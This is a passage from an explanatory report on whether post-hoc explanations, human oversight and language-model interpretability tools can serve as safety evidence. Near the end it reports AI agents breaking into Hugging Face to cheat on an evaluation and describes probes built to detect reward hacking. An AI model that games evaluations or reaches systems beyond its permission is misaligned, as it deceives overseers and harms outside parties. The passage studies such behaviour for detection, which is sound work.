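Later work has weakened the verdict on particular methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that if an image contains only a digit, the correct heatmap for a trained network and the heatmap for a random one may both show the digit. They built tasks where the two should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network and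 only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a useless method can get an excellent score on the test, because the test rewards heatmaps that change and random noise changes completely every time. They also note that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. In their experiments, guided backpropagation predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than plain or integrated gradients did, although it does badly on the scrambling test.

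Developers can also adjust a method until it passes the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for two methods by comparing each pixel's contribution to the chosen answer with its contributions to all the other answers. Given what Binder and colleagues showed about noise, passing is weak evidence that a method's explanations are faithful to the model.

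The test rests on the principle that an explanation cannot help anyone debug a model if it does not depend on that model. This principle still stands, and Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept it. The warning against judging heatmaps by eye also still stands, because an edge detector can produce a convincing heatmap.

### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes to each, too small for people to notice, that would alter the explanation but not the classification. The attack worked on gradients, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT. In some cases, the highlighted area moved from the object to a part of the picture that people would consider irrelevant.

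Two nearly identical inputs can produce very different heatmaps that are both correct, though the difference would alarm a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. For example, a network can output the larger of two readings by computing x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (0.501, 0.500) the output depends only on the first reading, and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.500, 0.501) it depends only on the second, and the gradient is (0, 1). The output is 0.501 both times, but the explanation reverses because the network has switched from one reading to the other.

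This kind of fragility is a property of the network, and developers can reduce it by training the network to respond more smoothly. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained to resist attacks meant to change their outputs also became easier to interpret.

Complete stability isn't even desirable. If an alarm sounds between 40 and 60 °C and an operator can change the temperature by up to 15 degrees, only cooling will silence the alarm at 42 °C, and only heating will at 58 °C. An attribution that shows the operator which way to change the temperature has to be negative at 42 °C and positive at 58 °C. Temperature matters everywhere in that range, so the attribution can't pass through zero and has to jump somewhere. Researchers have proved in general that no attribution method can be stable everywhere and also always point to a change that works.

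A certifier can still use instability to judge how widely an explanation applies. If the explanation for one X-ray changes completely when the brightness rises by 1%, it describes only that image and supports no conclusion about similar ones.

### Removing what the explanation marks as important

If a heatmap marks the pixels a network relies on, deleting them should sharply reduce the network's accuracy. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may lower accuracy.

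Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by deleting the pixels each explanation method ranked highest from every training and test image, then training a new network on what was left. Many popular methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that average over many noisy copies of an image did clearly better. Photographs are also highly redundant. With 90% of pixels deleted at random, a retrained network still classified about 64% of a standard set of photographs correctly, compared with 77% for the original network.

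Some methods have since passed these tests. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that saliency maps passed when produced by a second model trained to find the parts of an image that matter to the classifier.

The test's main weakness is that the retrained network is different from the one being explained. For example, if the alarm that uses only the first of two matching pressure sensors is retrained without that sensor's readings, the new alarm will work perfectly from the second. By this test, the correct explanation, that only the first sensor matters to the original alarm, looks worthless. The test measures whether the deleted information was available elsewhere in the data, which is useful to know but is more a fact about the data than about the original alarm.

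Madsen and colleagues propose training a network from the start on inputs with parts missing, which avoids both difficulties. The developer must plan for the test in advance, so this approach does not help with a finished product from someone else.

### Disagreement, deception and the radiologists' markings

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied several explanation methods to the same predictions and measured how often the methods agreed on the most important features, their order and their signs. The methods often disagreed. Data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their own work and had no principled way to resolve them.

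When two explanation methods disagree, it does not prove that either is wrong. The two versions of SHAP, for instance, gave the matching sensors different values, and both were correct because they measure different things. The danger is in treating all these values as measures of one thing called importance. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are correct either, since two methods that use a black baseline will both overlook a black crack.

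Retraining is a further source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee a ranking that is faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it never declares a tie. Suppose a developer trains the tank alarm twice, and the two alarms are equally accurate, but one happens to use the first sensor and the other the second. A faithful ranking must put a different sensor on top for each alarm, while a stable and complete ranking must put the same one on top for both. The suggested solution is to average over many trained models and accept ties. This helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information, but a certifier has to approve one particular alarm and needs to know which sensor that alarm uses.

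A developer may also mislead deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided by race or sex on real records, while LIME and SHAP ranked harmless features at the top. Other researchers have since manipulated gradient-based explanations. These results depend on a dishonest developer, so they don't show that the methods often fail this way by accident. But a manufacturer seeking approval has an obvious motive to mislead, so a certifier should not accept its SHAP values as proof that a model ignores some feature. A more direct check is to compare the model's outputs for real people who differ in race but are otherwise alike.

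In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had radiologists outline signs of disease on chest X-rays and measured how well seven heatmap methods found the same areas. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven did significantly worse than a radiologist who marked the X-rays for comparison. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologist was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

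A doctor should therefore not use such a heatmap to locate disease. An inspector looking for hairline cracks should be at least as wary, because cracks are also small and irregular.

Agreement with a radiologist's markings is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful to the model. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors have already inserted to treat it, a faithful heatmap will mark the tube and score worse than an unfaithful one that marks the lung and hides the fault. A network's output can also depend on healthy tissue for a good reason. For example, a network may subtract the brightness of the tissue around a spot from the brightness of the spot itself to correct for the exposure of the X-ray. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should assign any importance to the surrounding tissue in such cases.

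### What a share cannot reveal

These experiments don't show whether a better method would solve the problem. The impossibility theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, shows that no method in a large class can solve it for one common use, predicting what will happen if a feature changes.

An input's SHAP value does not always show whether increasing that input will raise or lower the model's score. For example, two alarms might each measure only pressure, with reference readings spread evenly from 6 to 10 bar. The first alarm's score is ReLU(x − 7), which rises with pressure above 7 bar. The second's is ReLU(9 − x), which falls as pressure rises to 9 bar. At 8 bar both scores are 1. Both also average 1.125 over the reference readings, because one curve is the other reflected about 8 bar. The SHAP value of pressure is the score minus the average, so it is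 −0.125 for both alarms, even though a small increase in pressure would raise the first score and lower the second.

The theorem extends this to integrated gradients and every other method that is complete (the feature attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output) and linear (when the model is a sum of functions of single features, the method treats each function separately).

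The proof assumes a flexible model and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input. These assumptions make it possible to give the curve any shape near the input, then adjust it further away until the share returns to its original value.

A rule could predict from a feature's share whether raising that feature will raise the output. The rule's score is its accuracy when the true answer is yes plus its accuracy when the true answer is no. A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering yes scores 1 + 0 = 1. Under the theorem, no rule based on the share can guarantee a score above 1.

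The sign can often mislead even for simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the share of x is a − 1, while the slope at the input is n·a − 1. Whenever a lies between 1/n and 1, the share is negative although raising x from 1 raises the output. If a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the sign misleads in 25% of cases for n = 2 and in 45% for n = 10. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues on eight datasets, the complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing.

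Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that Shapley values are meant to divide the difference between an output and an average among the input features, not to predict the effect of a change. They do divide it exactly, and the theorem doesn't challenge that use. It also doesn't rule out answering a precise question by running the model repeatedly. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, this takes about 20,000 runs, or about 20 seconds on a computer that processes 1,000 inputs a second.

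### Three measures that disagree

Researchers would like a single number for how faithful an explanation is, and they have proposed dozens. Three common ones use the model's score s(x) for the answer being explained. Two of them apply to a set R of features that the explanation picks out:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the chosen features nearly reproduce the score by themselves. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the score collapses without them. The third measure applies to a full list of attributions φ:

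infidelity = average of (Σφᵢ·Iᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, I is a random change to the input. The sum Σφᵢ·Iᵢ is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Low infidelity is good because it means the two are close.

The runway network that needs either painted markings or edge lights shows how two of these measures can conflict. An explanation that names only the markings has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the score stays at 1 when only the markings are kept. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value for this network, because the lights keep the score at 1 when the markings are removed. The explanation is therefore correct as a claim that the markings were enough, but not as a claim that they were necessary.

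*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of the three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Its example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For the two measures that need a set R, R is the two features with the highest attributions.

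| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first explanation exactly matches the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But without the other features, features 1 and 2 are nearly useless and give a score of only 1.

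Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They don't conclude that faithfulness is meaningless, but people have to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. A certifier therefore has to choose the measure before seeing any scores. Otherwise a manufacturer with three mediocre explanations can find a measure that favours whichever one it prefers.

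Even the right measure has the same problem as the grey holes, because the gap itself may cause part of the change in score.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed a different test in September 2026. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's outputs from it:

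1. Explain the model's outputs on the training data.
2. For each feature, draw a curve of its average effect at each value.
3. For a new case, read the effect of each feature from its curve and add them up.
4. Compare the total with the model's actual output.

R² measures how well the totals match the model's outputs. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if the totals do no better than always giving the model's average output. Only the sum's overall starting level is fitted to the model's outputs, so a learning algorithm can't make up for a poor explanation.

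The test covered 13 real tabular datasets and four kinds of model. Besides SHAP and LIME, it included two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies, and accumulated local effects produce a similar curve using only small, realistic changes to the feature.

| Method | R² | R² after shuffling each curve's values |
|---|---|---|
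| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

In the last column, damaged explanations do worse than no explanation, which shows that the score depends on what the explanation contains. LIME's low score is partly due to scale. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be stretched or shrunk to fit, LIME rose to 0.762 and SHAP only to 0.823. The ranking also depends on the data. On artificial datasets with independent features, partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP, as a theorem in the paper predicts.

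Selbæk and Hammer then tested the measures themselves by checking whether each one rated an intact explanation above a damaged copy, as a sound measure should. Infidelity rated the intact explanation above the shuffled one in only 35% of cases, probably because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged and infidelity mostly responds to size. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features were wrong about two times in three. Averaged over all the kinds of damage, an older measure, faithfulness correlation, was right 98% of the time and the new test 97%, a difference that could be due to chance. The new test is therefore no better than the best existing one at spotting damage, but the experiment shows that people can check a measure before relying on it.

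An average R² is a poor guide to rare failures. Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset because partial dependence was so inaccurate for one model that the result dominated every average. They report the exclusion openly, and it was reasonable for a comparison of methods, but a safety assessor would want to examine that case first.

They also see some support in their results for explaining black boxes rather than following Rudin's recommendation to replace them. On average, the black boxes scored 0.917 at predicting the real outcomes, an additive model trained directly on the data scored 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. They suggest that little is lost by using an accurate black box with a good explanation. But the black boxes' 0.017 advantage over the additive model comes from combinations of features, which an explanation that adds up separate effects can't show.

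### Uses that survive

The evidence against post-hoc explanations is a much bigger problem when people treat them as findings than when people use them to suggest experiments, which can then test whether the explanations are correct.

Suppose a heatmap for the network that inspects aircraft parts highlights a stamp that one factory puts in the corner of X-rays of parts it has already rejected. The developer can copy the stamp onto 200 X-rays of sound parts and run them through the network. If the damage scores jump, the network uses the stamp, even if the heatmap highlighted it by accident. If the scores don't change, the developer has spent only an afternoon on the test. A developer can likewise check LIME's finding that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting" by deleting the word and seeing whether the answer changes.

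An accident investigator can likewise reproduce the error, use several explanation methods to list possible causes, and then alter each one to see whether the error disappears. Disagreement between methods does little harm here, since it only makes the list longer.

A heatmap can reveal a spurious cue, but one without a suspicious region does not show that the network is free of such cues. The cue may be a tint that covers the whole picture, or the choice of baseline may have hidden it. Two cues may also be redundant, so that removing either one alone does not change the output. Heatmaps can still help a developer look for faults, since finding any fault is useful. But a certifier usually needs assurance that no dangerous fault remains, which heatmaps cannot provide, however many are free of suspicious regions.

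An explanation can support a certifier's decision when it makes a narrow claim that someone can verify by proof or by trying every case. One example is the earlier claim that, given certain pressure readings, the tank alarm sounds at any temperature. The certifier then relies on the proof or the trial, regardless of which method suggested the claim.

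## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

Many networks in safety-critical work only advise a doctor, pilot or controller, who makes the decision. Manufacturers and regulators hope that explanations will help this person recognise bad advice, but even a faithful explanation may not. For example, a heatmap might correctly show that a network diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. To benefit from it, the doctor has to look at the heatmap, realise that the stamp is not a sign of disease, doubt the diagnosis, and then make a better one without the network.

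Users can err by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting right advice (under-reliance). An explanation that only makes people trust a system more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and average accuracy can hide the increase. For example, a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If explanations lead users to follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they gain 4 points of accuracy by accepting more right answers and lose 1 point by accepting more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises by 3 points, although they catch fewer of the model's errors.

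### Recent experiments

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But the explanations made people more willing to follow advice in general, with no clear difference between right and wrong advice.

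In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model also made people follow predictions more often. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a set of difficult questions right by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing its explanation, they were more confident but got 48.8% right. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by always copying its answer.

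Experiments with medical experts have produced similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its included studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

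Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured each kind of error separately. They asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them the answers from a language model called CORA, with the medical sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answers and could change their own answers. Like an explanation, a citation gives the reader a reason to accept an answer, though it does not describe how the model works.

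Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they used the advice depended strongly on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

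CORA was right more often when its citations supported its answer, so the citations were a useful signal on average. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, physicians who had answered correctly usually switched to it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of the difference in how often physicians switched may arise because wrong answers with apparent support were also more plausible in other ways.

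### Errors that users do not expect

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately gave 457 clinicians a biased model. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each then judged three cases with help from an ordinary model and three with help from a biased one. A random half also saw explanations that marked parts of the X-ray.

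| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

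Some of these explanations highlighted clearly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians were shown this evidence of bias, but it did not help them recover from being misled by the AI.

Developers and certifiers have more time than a clinician, but they may not know what fault to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on a spurious cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants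 about possible spurious cues.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. Without a warning, explanations raised some doubt about the faulty model, but lowered its rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People rejected the model only when they had both a warning and the concept method, which requires somebody to name the suspected cue in advance.

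A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the tag is in the image, and an engineer who does not suspect the tag may never examine such an image. Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, so a suspicious heatmap may be a false alarm. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still reveal unknown cues. However, it bases this on a numerical score, and people may not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

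### Readable models can distract people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when the model is simple enough to read. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features, and they saw either its full calculation or only its result.

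People who saw the two-feature model's calculation were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. People who saw a model's calculation were also worse at correcting large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause, and that people who were busy with the calculation may have overlooked how odd the apartment was.

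This does not weaken the case for readable models in certification, because a certifier can spend weeks examining a model and deliberately search for unusual inputs, whereas a user has to judge one case at a time, often quickly.

### Are people and AI better together?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all the studies they list, the model alone would have done better than people with its help. In a study of apartment prices, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, but the model's own error was $200,000. In another study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the model was right 87% of the time.

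Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI gave only its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that led to its answer.

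Explanations added no significant benefit on any of the tasks, even when a person wrote or selected them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to see, and participants may have learned to rely on it less.

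Showing a model's confidence is thus a simpler alternative to an explanation, but only if that confidence is accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the confidence scores of their review models before using them.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also find that human-AI teams rarely beat their better member. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered over 100 studies, people working with AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger one, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

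The same researchers now run a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. Its October 2026 version (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers about generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Chanda and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Physicians were right in 82.6% of cases with CORA's help, but the study's published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same cases.

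Explanations were associated with larger gains for people using AI over people working alone. This is the best recent evidence for explanations, but it is exploratory because studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways. It also cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors, because the comparison is with people who had no AI and combines accuracy with other outcomes such as speed and creative quality.

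### Where explanations have helped

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations. With explanations, they did better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Less experienced clinicians may benefit most. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. It also cites a study in which radiologists did better with explanations of individual features than with comparisons to typical cases.

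Some positive results don't show whether explanations help people catch errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but the advice they saw was always correct, so any display that increased their trust in it would have improved their scores.

Air traffic controllers have caught real errors with the help of a display. In a study by Procter and colleagues, for example, they noticed that the program Hawk was needlessly treating a 12-knot speed difference as a problem. At that rate, a faster aircraft takes 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles, the minimum separation. A controller can check this in seconds. The same display did not show why Hawk kept steering another aircraft when it could have let that aircraft resume its own navigation.

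This example suggests that successful explanations make an answer faster to check than to work out. Finding a way through a maze is slow, but it takes only a moment to follow a line drawn through it and see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap on a lung scan does not speed up checking in this way, because the doctor still has to decide whether the marked shadow is a tumour.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explanations may work better on difficult or highly rewarded tasks, where checking is more worth the effort. However, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, cites research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

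Whether explanations help also depends on their form. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public and found that written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect. Highlighting directs readers to evidence they can judge for themselves, whereas a written argument may persuade them not to check the evidence.

### Pilots and time pressure

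Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport in a simulator. The system ranked the airports and used coloured highlights to show which criteria each one failed. In one scenario the system, which had no data on traffic, favoured Hanover even though the airport was nearly full. The highlights correctly showed how the system had rated each airport, but they could not reveal the traffic problem because its ratings did not include traffic.

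| System | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

Only the last group differed significantly from the pilots without AI, and the groups were small. The experiment did not test recommendations without highlights, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanation. The two pilots in the last group who thought of traffic had ignored the recommendations and reasoned independently.

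These pilots were under no time pressure, so haste does not explain their mistake. In an urgent medical emergency, pilots who received only recommendations decided no faster than pilots without AI, apparently because they first had to check the advice. Pilots who had also received hints during normal flight decided 82 seconds faster than the recommendations-only group, although the statistical evidence is weak. Many of the pilots who had received hints already had a plan, and the recommendation only confirmed it.

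Under time pressure, people seem to stick with the first judgment, whether it is the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who began with an AI prediction moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, people made their own decision first, and more time made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. A designer can therefore ask users to decide before they see the advice, but users then accept less of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and deciding first may take time that a pilot does not have.

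AI can help even when people must decide quickly. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical professionals limited time to decide on life-saving treatment for injured children in simulated cases. They made better decisions with a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than with no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions.

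### How much safety can a human overseer add?

The law often requires human oversight, and a safety case may rely on it to stop a network's errors. If a network is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the overseer catches 65% of its errors, uncaught errors fall to about one in 2,900 outputs. The 65% is about the rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept a correct answer when CORA contradicted it. To reduce uncaught errors to one in a million, the overseer would have to catch 99.9% of them.

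Overseers also introduce errors. If this overseer replaces 1% of the network's right outputs with wrong ones, the error rate rises to about 1%, ten times worse than the network alone. Interventions do much less harm when there is a safe fallback. Breaking off a landing needlessly uses some extra time and fuel, whereas overruling a correct diagnosis may harm the patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes several fallbacks for air traffic controllers, including consulting a pilot or supervisor and temporarily switching from an AI function to manual procedures.

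Even experienced professionals can miss many of a model's errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system that gave no explanations. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

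A manufacturer who wants credit for human oversight should therefore measure how many errors the overseers catch with the explanations, workload and time limits they will have in service. One way to do this is to plant wrong outputs in a simulator. Under the rule from the section on testing, overseers would have to catch 3,000 planted errors without a miss to support a claim that they miss at most one in 1,000. Even that result could overstate how well they would do in service, because an overseer who meets many errors in a test will probably be more alert than one who has seen none for months.

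## Can a language model's internals or written reasoning serve as safety evidence?

CORA, which advised physicians on skin disease in Chanda and colleagues' 2026 trial, is a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The physicians could weigh each of CORA's answers before using it. Other language models work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names critical national infrastructure as one setting where people may use such agents.

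Agents can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

### Why language models are a harder case

The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs, each with a known range, whereas a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of only 100 tokens, and nobody knows how often users will type each one. Developers therefore struggle to define an operational design domain, let alone collect data that cover it.

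They also can't write a full specification. For a language model that advises the operators of a chemical plant, "never recommend a dangerous action" is a sensible requirement, but no formula over words separates dangerous recommendations from safe ones. Exact proof is infeasible for the same reason and because of the models' size. Language models have billions of parameters, and verifiers already struggle with image transformers that have about 70,000.

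Steerling-8B has named concepts built in, but most language models have no such readable part. For those models, researchers look for safety evidence in the numbers the network calculates and in the text it writes before it answers.

### Four ways to read internal activity

For each piece of text, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers h, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them:

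score = w·h + b

To build a probe, developers collect activations from cases they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest solutions to a programming task, and fit the weights w and the constant b. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A probe needs little computation, so it can check a model while the model works, but it detects only the kinds of behaviour that developers have labelled.

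A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It splits h into many features, of which only a few are active at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i, and dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that represents the feature. Training makes the sum match h as closely as possible while keeping nearly every aᵢ at zero. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For example, they might name a feature "damaged equipment" if it responds to "cracked pipe" and "leaking valve". The name is a guess based on those examples, and the feature may also respond to texts that nobody looked at.

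Circuit tracing calculates, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers. Researchers draw the result as a graph from the input words to the answer. In the plant, such a graph might run from "9 bar" through "pressure too high" to "shut down". The graph usually describes a more readable substitute that imitates the network, so, as with any surrogate, it may not match the network's own computation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*, a research digest, reports that these graphs worked on several models but could explain only a minority of prompts.

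The newest approach translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives the activations h and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h.
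3. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction closer to the original.

This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. The first copy could write "the pipe is cold" whenever the pressure was high, and the second could learn what the phrase stood for. Starting from copies that already use words normally makes such a code less likely but does not rule it out. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked their main findings by other methods.

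### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

Suppose two activations in the plant adviser, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 when the pressure is high and 0 otherwise, and the score for "shut down" is 3·h₁. A probe that reads h₂ will always detect high pressure, even though the model never uses h₂ for its advice. The probe's success therefore shows only that the information is present.

Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing activity inside the network and observing the output. In ablation, they remove activity. Setting h₂ to zero leaves the score at 3, while setting h₁ to zero lowers the score to 0. In steering, they add activity instead.

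Interventions can also give misleading results. If a model uses two interchangeable activations, removing one may change nothing, as with redundant cues in an image. A large artificial change may also push the network into a state that no real text produces.

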